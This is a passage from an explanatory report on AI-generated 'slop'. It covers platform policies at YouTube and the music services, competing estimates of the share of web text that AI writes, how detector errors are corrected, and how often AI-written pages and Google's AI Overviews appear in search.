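Strict enforcement also affects human creators. Many run "faceless" channels, where they narrate or animate videos without appearing in them. Constantin reported in June 2026 that some whose work was entirely human-made felt penalised because YouTube's recommendations now favoured hosts who appear on camera. The number of creators affected is unclear, and a channel can lose views for many other reasons.

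YouTube's written rules do give on-camera hosts one advantage. Under a separate rule on reused content, a channel can lose its income if reviewers cannot clearly tell that its owner made the videos. YouTube's examples of acceptable material include a video that mainly features its uploader. A creator who works from stock footage and a voice-over has to prove authorship another way.

YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. Critics doubt that viewers can judge this accurately, and some suspect that Google will use the answers to train its own video generators. The doubts about accuracy are reasonable, since the professional editors in Shaib and colleagues' study barely agreed on which texts were slop. Averaging thousands of ratings would cancel out random mistakes, but not a bias that many viewers share, such as suspicion of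 any video whose narrator has a flat voice.

Even an accurate check would penalise some human creators. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 faceless channels are slop and the rest are human-made. A check that catches 90 percent of the slop and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human channels would penalise 180 slop channels and 40 human ones, so nearly one penalty in five would fall on a human creator.

Google's search penalties have a similar side effect. One of GSQi's four sites had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85 percent of them built from templates. The rest included user contributions that looked genuine, but the update hit sections across the whole site.

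### The conflict of interest

Critics reply that the companies help supply the slop they promise to control. eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* (2026) calls this ironic because Mohan also reported in his letter that an average of more than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025. Google makes both the Gemini models, which can write web pages, and the Veo generator in Shorts.

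Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, from August 2026, argues that YouTube does less about AI slop than the music services because of its business model. Subscriptions largely fund Spotify, Apple Music and TIDAL, and all streams share one pool of royalties. If a pool of $1,000 covers 100,000 streams, each earns 1 cent. If AI tracks add 25,000 streams, each earns 0.8 cents, so human musicians lose a fifth of their royalties and have reason to complain to the service. YouTube sells advertising, so an extra AI video gives it another place to put an ad.

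According to the article, on 24 August 2026 YouTube also began to count a view on a long video as soon as playback starts, rather than after roughly 10 to 30 seconds of watching. Some creators fear this rewards clips that are good only at attracting a click. But YouTube says its recommendations rely on predicted watch time and satisfaction, so the change may inflate slop's public view counts without spreading it further.

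The companies answer that slop costs them money in the end. Halprin said that viewers find manipulative videos off-putting and may not return to the channel, or even to YouTube. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) notes that YouTube competes with television for advertising budgets, and that advertisers increasingly check what their commercials appear beside. YouTube has accepted a short-term loss of views before, when it switched to watch time in 2012. On the generators, Mohan says that AI is a creative tool like the synthesizer or Photoshop. In search, Google says that its spam policies also apply to its own sites.

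That answer is convincing for slop that annoys people but weaker for slop they enjoy, such as the AI-generated cat melodrama. YouTube profits when viewers watch it to the end and come back for more, even if a human animator has lost an audience.

Music services base their rules more directly on whether a work is AI-generated. In August 2026 Spotify said it would put "AI Persona" tags on the profiles of AI-generated artists and exclude them from editorial and algorithmic recommendations. Apple Music has introduced a "Made With AI" label, and TIDAL has stopped paying royalties on AI tracks. YouTube also has AI labels, but it bases payment mainly on quality. Spotify's rule would keep even a good AI-generated song out of recommendations, which protects human musicians better than YouTube's approach protects video makers. But the rule depends on Spotify identifying AI-generated artists correctly,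 and a human musician tagged by mistake would lose those recommendations.

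## How much of the web's text is machine-written

Researchers estimating how much of the text available on the web is AI-generated can tolerate mistakes about single pages if they know how often their detector makes them, whereas Spotify has to judge each artist individually. Four teams have recently made such estimates, and their headline figures range from 10 to 50 percent, mostly because they counted different things.

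### Four counts

Three of the teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes each scan. It misses pages behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block its crawler, so it holds little from the big social networks.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count. It sampled about 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. It included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, and counted those whose text a language model had written or revised. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages met that definition. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

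The team also ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the most linked sites, such as WordPress.org, the European Union's and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least linked, which include dog walkers, roofing contractors and personal pages. Google uses links as a sign of quality, so the sites with the most AI text are at a disadvantage in its rankings. AI text appeared on 32.8 percent of English-only pages and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. It appeared on 29.5 percent of pages at .com addresses, but only about 6 percent at .gov and .edu addresses.

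In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower number for the Pew Research Center. They ran 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans through Open Pangram, which was also the main detector in the larger study. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent did.

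By the first half of 2025, as many as 35 percent of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers aimed to collect 10,000 newly archived addresses a month from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one from each site. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram v3, a commercial AI detector, if it had at least 100 words.

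The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies win visitors from search. Graphite selected 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the verdicts of three commercial detectors. It counted an article as AI-generated if, roughly, a model had written more than half of it. These articles made up 36 percent of new ones a year after ChatGPT came out and 48 percent after two years. The share then levelled off, at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers held back because AI articles did poorly in its separate study of Google rankings.

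| Study | Pages sampled | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | A model wrote or edited the text | Yes | 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | No | 10% in July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | A model wrote or assisted with the text | No | 35% by mid-2025 |
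| Graphite | New English articles | A model wrote more than half | No | 50% in early 2026 |

### Why the figures differ

Most of the spread comes from the age of the pages, because the many pages people wrote before ChatGPT existed lower the overall share. If 290 of every 1,000 pages date from after ChatGPT's release and 35 percent of those contain AI text, that makes about 100 AI pages, or 10 percent of the thousand. Bestvater and colleagues' two figures would therefore be consistent if somewhat under a third of the web were that new.

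The 35 percent figure is the less reliable of the two. According to Pew Research Center's methodology page, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date. In a sample of 10,000, that leaves 1,000 to 1,500 pages, and fewer once the older ones are removed. Dated pages are also not typical of the web, since news sites and blogs date their pages but a plumber's home page generally has no date. The figure also covers everything since November 2022, including early 2023, when few people were publishing AI text, so the share among the newest pages is probably higher.

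Graphite reports a higher share than Dolezal and colleagues, even though its definition is stricter and doesn't count light AI edits. The difference is probably due to the kinds of pages sampled. Graphite accepted only articles with a publication date and with markup, code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who add that code tend to want search traffic, and they have the most to gain from cheap text. Dolezal and colleagues included any new page with a long enough paragraph. They also dated each page by its first appearance in the archive, so a page from 2015 that the archive first found in 2025 counts as new, which lowers the AI share. Their limit of one page per site raises the share, because small sites contain more AI text and count as much as huge ones.

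Estimates for particular kinds of writing vary even more. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites estimates of about 9 percent for US newspaper articles, up to 24 percent for corporate press releases and more than 5 percent for new English Wikipedia articles. The search-analysis firm Ahrefs found some AI involvement in about three quarters of newly crawled pages, though that involvement can be as little as one rewritten paragraph.

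The trends also differ, with Graphite's share flat and Visokay and colleagues' accelerating. A flat share of new pages can still raise the share of all pages. If half of new pages are AI-generated, the overall share rises towards half as they accumulate, though the rise should slow as it gets closer. Part of the acceleration comes from the share among new pages, which was still rising in 2023 and 2024. The rest may come from shop and service pages, which Graphite leaves out, or from light editing, which its more-than-half rule ignores. Nobody has tested either of these last two explanations.

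None of the four counts measures slop, but Dolezal and colleagues did look at some of the qualities people complain about. On their measure, AI pages were 33 percent more similar to each other than human pages were, and the AI pages were also much more positive in tone. But when 50 paid fact-checkers examined claims from the pages, months with more AI text didn't have more false claims. That comparison rests on about 33 monthly figures, so it could easily have missed a modest increase.

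### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector flags the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it gets wrong. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The flagged share *q* is then

*q* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

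Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, its earlier study from October 2025, supplies numbers to try it on. Graphite ran a detector made by the company Surfer on 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT, and the detector flagged 4.2 percent of them. It then generated 6,009 articles with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the detector caught 99.4 percent. With *f* = 0.042 and *s* = 0.994, a flagged share of 50 percent becomes

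(0.50 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042) = 0.481

or 48.1 percent. A flagged share of 14 percent becomes 10.3 percent. The correction takes off 1.9 points in the first case and 3.7 in the second, because a web with fewer AI pages has more human pages for the detector to flag by mistake.

The 4.2 percent false-positive rate is a sound estimate because it comes from real articles of the same kind. The 99.4 percent detection rate is probably too high, because all 6,009 test articles came from a single model and nobody edited them. Publishers use many models, and some publishers rewrite the draft or ask for a particular voice. Graphite notes that it didn't test articles that AI drafted and people then edited, which it thinks may be more common than purely AI-generated ones.

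The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. When newer models wrote from a short, plain prompt, the detectors missed at most 1 percent of the passages. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10, 11 and 18 percent of these pieces, and between 24 and 29 percent of the scientific ones. A content farm has little reason to imitate a well-known scientist, so the test exaggerates the problem for ordinary web pages, but it shows how much the prompt matters. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught only 72 percent of the AI text in a public collection, most of it from models of around 2023.

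Here is how the two flagged shares change if sensitivity is lower and the false positive rate stays at 4.2 percent:

| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | Flagged 14% becomes | Flagged 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | Graphite's test on GPT-4o articles | 10.3% | 48.1% |
| 82% | The worst detector in Epoch AI's imitation test | 12.6% | 58.9% |
| 72% | Open Pangram on older AI text | 14.5% | 67.6% |

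The table only illustrates the size of the effect, because the lower two sensitivities belong to other detectors. When the AI share is high, missed AI pages affect the estimate far more than wrongly flagged human ones. The estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated could therefore be too low. Graphite's 2026 study used better detectors, but it tested those on unedited articles too.

A detector's false positive rate can also be higher on real web pages than on the collection used to set its cut-off. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off to flag 1 percent of human text in a standard collection. It flagged 4.5 percent of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

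The team corrected for this with a version of the formula that estimates separate false positive rates for different languages, text lengths and types of site, and combines Open Pangram with a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a margin of less than one percentage point either way. That margin assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed at most once, after 2021. The assumption matters because a detector could flag more pages in 2026 than in 2021 either because AI text has spread or because the detector has started to flag more human text, and the flags alone don't show which. When Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the latest scans fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed.

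Some evidence of a real rise in AI text doesn't rely on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted features typical of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT came out. Em dashes went from about 6 to 11 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and the use of certain words common in AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. People can pick up these habits from reading AI text, so the counts are better evidence that AI text is increasing than of its exact share.

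### A tenth or a third of English pages

The hardest gap to explain is between Bestvater and colleagues' estimate of 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8 percent for English-only pages. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and their latest scans are only a month apart.

A large part of the gap comes from pages with hardly any text. Visokay and colleagues left out login screens, menus and other pages with under 500 characters, and only 58 percent of the pages in the archive passed. Pew Research Center's methodology page mentions no minimum length. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, 32.8 percent of the longer pages would be about 19 percent of all pages. (The 58 percent covers all languages, so this is approximate.)

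The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main article from each page, while Bestvater and colleagues used the page's whole body text, which can include menus, cookie notices and footers. Human-written boilerplate around an AI-written article makes the text score as more human.

The two studies also used different cut-offs. Bestvater and colleagues flagged any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold chosen to match Pangram's commercial detector. This flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in the larger study. A method with fewer false alarms usually misses more AI text, and Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for misses. With a false-alarm rate *f* of 1 percent and a detection rate *s* of 72 percent, their estimate rises from 10 percent to 12.7 percent. If their method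 catches only half of AI pages, the estimate rises to 18.4 percent, close to the other study's 19 percent.

Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the figures. They estimated that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction, and wrote that this range "brackets" the 10 percent, but the whole range lies above 10. That leaves a gap of 3 to 9 points, and the most likely causes are the cut-off and the missing correction.

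The share among pages with a reasonable amount of text is more useful to readers, since people don't visit pages like login screens for information. Dividing the corrected 12.7 percent by 58 percent gives about 22 percent on that basis. Together, the two studies give a range of a fifth to a third for the share of English pages with AI-written or AI-edited text. The 10 percent figure is best treated as a minimum.

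### Where text detectors fail

Detectors do badly on short texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 62 percent of AI texts of one to ten words and wrongly flagged 35 percent of human ones. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words to work. Visokay and colleagues kept only longer pages for this reason, so their count leaves out individual comments, reviews and social media posts.

Open Pangram also performs poorly in other languages. It caught only 36 percent of AI text in a test set covering eight languages other than English, while Pangram's commercial model caught 71 percent of the same texts. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 17.0 percent for pages without English depends heavily on how they adjust for the missed text, and their alternative models gave figures from 13.3 to 18.4 percent.

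Detectors give very different results on text that a person and a model wrote together. In one collection of such texts, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Neither result is simply wrong, because there is no agreed point at which AI passages turn a human text into an AI text.

Detectors' most serious weakness is that they often miss AI text that has been reworded. Madler reviews earlier work on detectors that judge a text by its words, including DetectGPT, which caught 70.3 percent of AI texts before researchers paraphrased them and 4.6 percent afterward. In another study, accuracy on paraphrased AI text fell as low as 26 percent. Companies now sell "humanizer" tools that do the rewording automatically. Watermarks don't solve the problem either. Anthropic says the one it introduced in August 2026 survives light editing but not a complete rewrite.

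Madler, who works at the firm Sitefire, took 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models each write a version of every post from a short brief. He then ran a classifier that used only how each post was organised. The AI posts tended more than the human ones to state their thesis and announce their structure before the first section, contrast an old way of working with a modern one, and restate the thesis at the end. The human posts mentioned specific dates more often.

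The classifier scored 97.0 on a scale where 100 means perfect sorting of both human and AI posts. Madler then had each model reword its own posts, which changed most of the phrasing, and the score fell only to 96.1. He didn't run word-based detectors on the reworded posts, so his evidence that those detectors fail comes from the earlier studies. His own method would also need care in a count of the whole web, because it wrongly flagged 15 to 18 of 235 human posts (6 to 8 percent) in one check, and the web includes more than company blog posts.

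All four counts relied on a Pangram detector, although Graphite averaged its results with those of two others and Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars. If many publishers have learned to reword their text in ways that Pangram misses, all four counts are too low, and their agreement doesn't rule this out. Pangram paid for or donated some of the detection in three of the studies. Dolezal and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues state that Pangram had no influence on their research.

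The same error rates affect a single writer very differently. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after announcing it, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues wrote that nobody had reached a conclusion.

### The forecast of 90 percent by 2026

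A much larger figure than any of these has circulated for years. *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes by the EU's police agency, Europol, said experts expected that "as much as 90 % of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". The report came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT.

The claim then became more definite as others repeated it. The headline of Maggie Harrison's article, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, changed Europol's "may be" to "will be". The World Economic Forum's *How can we combat the worrying rise in the use of deepfakes* (2023) kept "may" but credited the figure to researchers.

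Europol's footnote cites only one source for the experts' estimate, Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, and gives no page number. Europol describes no survey or calculation behind the figure. The estimate was presented to readers as the view of police experts, and later of researchers, but it goes back to one popular book.

The forecast of 90 percent was far too high for text. In August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The figures for new content are higher. The AI share of new articles in Graphite's sample has stayed at half, and Ahrefs, which used the loosest definition, found some AI involvement in three quarters of new pages. If the share of all web pages with AI text kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach 90 percent in late 2034.

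Europol's forecast was about all synthetic media, including images, audio and video, which it defined as anything that AI had "generated or manipulated". Counts of text can't show whether the forecast failed for images, audio and video.

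## How much machine-made material search engines show

Search results are a small, ranked selection from the web, so their share of AI text can differ from the web's. Three companies that sell tools or advice to website owners have run AI detectors on pages that rank highly in Google. In their latest figures, 14 to 20 percent of the results are mostly AI-generated. Google also now places its own AI-generated text, called an AI Overview, above the links in about half of searches.

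### The Ahrefs count

*Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* (2026) reports the largest count. Its author, Ryan Law, is director of content marketing at Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. He collected the top 10 Google results for 100,000 searches in June 2026, or 1,000,000 pages. He could run Ahrefs' own detector, which estimates how much of a page's text an AI model wrote, on about 150,000 of them.

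In the top three positions, 54.7 percent of the tested pages had less than 20 percent AI text. At the other end, 9.0 percent had at least 80 percent AI text, and the detector rated 5.3 percent as entirely AI-written. Heavily AI-written pages become slightly more common further down:

| Position in Google | Pages with at least 80% AI text | Pages with at least 50% AI text | Average share of AI text |
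|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 16.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 20.1% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 21.2% | 30.9% |

Across all ten positions, about 10 percent of pages had at least 80 percent AI text, so a typical results page has one such link. These pages would get 8.4 percent of clicks if every searcher clicked the first result and 11.7 percent if everyone clicked the tenth. Any other pattern of clicking would give a share in between, as long as AI-written and human-written pages in the same position attract equal numbers of clicks.

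Law also checked whether Google adds AI-written pages to its index. He drew a new sample from Ahrefs' database, with one page per site, and about 100,000 of the pages had enough text to test. Google had indexed 49.3 percent of the pages with little AI text and 40.4 percent of the pages with at least 80 percent AI text. The gap would have been much bigger if Google kept AI text out of its index.

Law's last comparison used impressions, the number of times a page appears in someone's search results. He followed about 81,000 pages between June 2025 and June 2026. Pages with less than 50 percent AI text received two to three times as many impressions as the others. But he doesn't say whether he compared averages or totals, and the low-AI groups contained about 52,000 pages, while the others contained about 29,000. If he compared totals, the difference in group size would account for much of the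 gap.

Law concludes that Google acts against bad content, and that AI text does worse because so much of it is bad. He lists common faults, such as repeating what other pages already say and leaving out images, links and first-hand experience. Another explanation he offers is that sites that rely on AI tend to be newer and less established. His data can't separate the two explanations.

### The untested 85 percent

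Law's detector did not analyze 850,000 of the million pages. About 700,000 were missing from Ahrefs' database, and another 150,000 had fewer than the 350 words the detector needs.

The short pages probably contain less AI text than the tested ones. On the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues found AI-written or AI-edited text on 30.2 percent of long pages and 15.2 percent of short ones. If the short pages in Law's sample were also half as likely to be heavily AI-written, the share among the 300,000 pages in Ahrefs' database would be about 8 percent instead of 10.

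The 700,000 missing pages could change the result more, in either direction. A crawler is likely to miss very new pages, which contain more AI text than old ones, but it also misses established publishers that block it. The share for the whole million would be about 17 percent if the missing pages were twice as likely as the tested ones to be heavily AI-written, and about 6 percent if they were half as likely.

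Ahrefs also has a commercial interest here. It sells publishing tools to marketers, and Law writes that many of them now avoid generative AI for fear of a Google penalty. He tells them they needn't fear one, which suits the company's business. His measurements are less encouraging than his message, though, because AI-heavy pages did worse on all three of his tests.

### What Graphite and Originality.ai found

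Graphite, the marketing agency that found that about half of new articles are AI-generated, has also studied which articles rank. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (October 2025), Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It kept only English-language articles and lists, and applied the same more-than-half rule it had used to count new articles.

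By this measure, 14 percent of the ranking articles were AI-generated, or about 10 percent after the correction for detector errors. Among articles in first place, 7 percent were AI-generated, or about 3 percent after the same correction. Graphite also picked search terms whose results included both kinds of article, chose one of each at random, and compared their positions. The human-written articles ranked higher on average, by more than chance would explain.

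Articles that the detector rated as more than 90 percent AI made up 4.5 percent of results on food and 4.7 percent on news, but 14.1 percent on productivity and 13.3 percent on cryptocurrency.

AI-generated articles make up half of new articles but only 14 percent of ranking ones, partly because the ranking ones include older pages, which also lower the AI share in counts of the whole web. If 40 percent of ranking articles were newer than ChatGPT and 35 percent of those were AI-generated, a plausible average for the period, the share would be 14 percent even if Google treated AI and human articles alike. Graphite doesn't report how old the ranking articles were, so nobody can tell from its figures how much Google's ranking holds back AI text. Its finding that human articles rank higher within the same results is stronger evidence that AI articles are at a disadvantage, although older articles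 have also had more time to attract links.

Ahrefs found that about 20 percent of pages were at least half AI-written, a higher share than Graphite found using a similar definition. The difference may reflect a real increase, since Ahrefs collected its results a year later, but Ahrefs also used a different detector and included pages that aren't articles.

Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, has published a longer series, *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*. The company chose 500 search terms of steady popularity, such as "how to screenshot on mac". It collected the top 20 results for each term every two months from January 2019 and tested archived copies of the pages. The detector flagged 2.3 percent of pages before the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most of those were probably false alarms, because almost nobody was publishing machine-written articles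 then. The flagged share was 7.43 percent in early March 2024, as Google began its campaign against scaled content abuse, and 10.18 percent later that month. It reached 19.10 percent in January 2025, the latest figure in the series.

Originality.ai's reported share of AI-generated results rose from 11.46 percent in late September 2024 to 17.96 percent five weeks later, after staying between 11 and 13 percent since April. Graphite found no such jump in the supply of new articles. An update to the detector or a change in which archived pages were available could cause a sudden rise like this, but Originality.ai doesn't mention either. The earlier figures are easier to trust because Graphite used Originality.ai's detector on its own search terms in May 2024 and got 12 percent, close to the 11.11 percent that Originality.ai reported that month.

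A company that sells AI detection benefits when people believe AI text is spreading, so the rising line also works as advertising.

### Laboratory tests and image search

Google's live results slightly favour human-written text. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies that found the opposite, in which AI-based search systems chose from a limited set of documents and favoured the AI-generated ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Google also weighs links, which new AI-written sites lack.

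One of the laboratory studies, from 2024, found that models that match typed queries to images rank AI-generated images higher. AI-generated pictures may therefore do better in image search than AI text does in web search, especially if the search software relies more on the picture than on the site that hosts it. The study tested models on fixed collections, so it can't show what share of Google Images is AI-generated.

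### Sites that rise and then collapse

Traffic to sites that publish AI text in bulk often climbs steeply and then drops just as fast. Search marketers call this pattern "Mount AI", after the shape of the traffic graph.

SE Ranking, another search-marketing company, produced this pattern on purpose in a 16-month experiment. Its marketing chief described the experiment in Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, and Khromova (2026), in *How AI-generated content performs in search*, gives the company's fuller account. SE Ranking bought 20 new domain names, each for a different subject, and published 100 articles on each on 5 and 6 November 2024. Its own AI writing tool produced each article in one click from a little-used "how to" search term. These terms averaged 106 searches a month. Nobody edited the text or added images, and no other websites linked to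 the sites.

Google indexed 71 percent of the 2,000 pages within 36 days, and 28 percent of them ranked in the top 100 for a search. By two and a half months, the sites had appeared in search results about 527,000 times and received 782 clicks. Around 3 February 2025, the share of pages in the top 100 fell to 3 percent. Most of the pages stayed in Google's index but ranked too low for many people to find them. After 16 months, the 2,000 pages had received 1,381 clicks, less than one each. Even at $10 in advertising revenue per 1,000 visits, the sites would have made about $14.

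Khromova thinks the new pages succeeded at first because Google was showing them for many searches to see whether they helped users. Law quotes a similar explanation from Dan Taylor, a search consultant, who says that Google may crawl a new site heavily at first to learn about it, then cut back if the site lacks the authority to justify the crawling.

SE Ranking's experiment had no comparison group of human-written articles on new domains, which might also have collapsed without links or a reputation. The company did publish six AI-drafted articles on its own established blog, where they received more than 2,300 clicks in about a year, and three were in the top 10 at the end of July 2025. But staff had planned and edited those articles, so the difference could come from the editing, the blog's reputation or both.

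Google's August 2025 spam update raised the share of the experiment's 2,000 unedited AI articles that ranked in the top 100 from 3 to 20 percent. Half of the 20 sites got a burst of impressions that lasted about two weeks, but six of those ten soon sank again. The update may have removed worse pages that had ranked above them.

In *It Works Until It Doesn't*, search consultant Lily Ray used traffic estimates from May 2026 to study more than 220 websites of businesses that were customers of AI content tools. She found that 54 percent of the sites had lost at least 30 percent of their peak search traffic, and 22 percent had lost at least 75 percent. Typically, a site added pages rapidly for six to twelve months, and its traffic peaked a few months later and fell steeply within the following year.

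Ray stresses that this is a correlation, and her method gives further reason for caution. She found the sites through the vendors' published success stories, so many entered the sample when they were doing unusually well and had more room to fall. She also measured losses from each site's peak, which makes almost any site look worse. Without similar figures for sites that didn't use AI tools, it's hard to know how much of the loss came from the AI text.

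Law's pages, by contrast, showed no sudden drop in impressions. Both findings can be right, because Law tracked only pages that were still online, while Ray found that many companies had deleted or redirected the pages featured in their success stories. Law's sample also included ordinary sites with some AI text, while Ray's was full of sites publishing hundreds or thousands of near-identical pages.

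The collapse of individual sites doesn't remove AI text from the results either. If a mass-published site is visible for three months, an operator who launches a new one every three months always has one in the results. The steady share that Graphite and Ahrefs measured could partly consist of a changing set of pages, each rising or falling in the rankings. The low earnings in SE Ranking's experiment suggest that this strategy would rarely be profitable with unedited text on new domains, but a publisher who bought an established site might do better.

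Even well-known AI-generated sites can lose visibility in search. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, became less visible in Google in late January and early February 2026, according to Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI search. ChatGPT and Google's own AI features also cited it less during that period.

### How often AI Overviews appear

Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews from pages it retrieves, and searchers get them without asking. Google said more than 2.5 billion people a month were using AI Overviews by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

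Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, simulating a phone in Newark, New Jersey. AI Overviews appeared on 65.6 percent of them, but the set contained many full questions, which are more likely to trigger one. The better guide is the 51.5 percent rate for a subset of 5,000 queries that real people had typed into a search engine. Those queries came from a collection published in 2020, so they may not match what people search for now.

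Other measurements give very different figures, mainly because they use different queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7 percent. Trending searches are often about breaking news, for which Google shows AI Overviews less often. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates from the analytics firms Similarweb and Semrush. At the other extreme, Peec AI tested 500,000 prompts, which tend to be longer than ordinary searches.

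| Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Shopping keywords | December 2025 | 17.4% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Similarweb's estimate | July 2026 | about 43% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Semrush's estimate | July 2026 | about 48% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Real users' queries | December 2025 | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
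| Peec AI's prompts | April 2026 | 86.7% | Peec AI |
| Requests for an explanation, from Reddit | December 2025 | 94.6% | Grossman and colleagues |

A reasonable estimate is that about half of ordinary searches show machine-made material. The share has risen quickly. Semrush found AI Overviews on 6.49 percent of US desktop searches in January 2025 and 13.14 percent in March, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews now show on 13% of searches*.

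Searches worded as questions are much more likely to produce an AI Overview. In Xu and colleagues' sample, one appeared for 64.7 percent of searches in the form of a question and 9.5 percent of other searches. Grossman and colleagues found the same pattern in shopping searches. A plain product name rarely produced an AI Overview, but a question about the same product did so 92 percent of the time.

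### Which pages the summaries draw on

Google says its AI Overviews are based on top web results, but they often link to different pages from the ones ranked below them. Grossman and colleagues compared the Overview's sources with the ranked results for each query, and on average only 18 percent of the pages on either list appeared on both. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because two runs of the same query produced AI Overviews whose sources overlapped by 66 percent.

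AI Overviews tend to draw on less prominent sites than ordinary search does. In ordinary search, 52.7 percent of first-placed results came from the 1,000 most popular sites, compared with 40.0 percent of the first sources in AI Overviews. Government and university sites appeared less often in the summaries, while Google's own sites, especially YouTube, appeared more often. The summaries were also less likely to draw on sites that block Google-Extended, a setting that keeps a site's text out of Gemini's training, even though Google says the setting has no effect on AI Overviews.

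Less popular sites aren't necessarily less reliable. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites scored higher for credibility than the other sites on the same results page, although 29.8 percent of the cited sites didn't appear on that page. Earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion, using broad categories that grouped careful news sites with careless ones. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4 percent of the rated sources in AI Overviews came from sites of doubtful credibility, slightly more than the 10.6 percent in ordinary results.

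The summaries can also misreport good sources. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. They found no support for 11.0 percent, either because the page contradicted the claim or, more often, because the text they retrieved didn't mention it. Grossman and colleagues recorded an AI Overview that reported Jake Paul had beaten Anthony Joshua in a boxing match that hadn't yet taken place. Only one of its cited sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, supported this.

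In December 2025, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that has since opted out of the AI features and kept its ordinary listings.

### AI-generated pages as sources for AI answers

An AI-written summary may rest on AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, tested this for four chatbots that search the web, though not for AI Overviews. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different pages that the chatbots cited. They could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the Pangram detector classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated.

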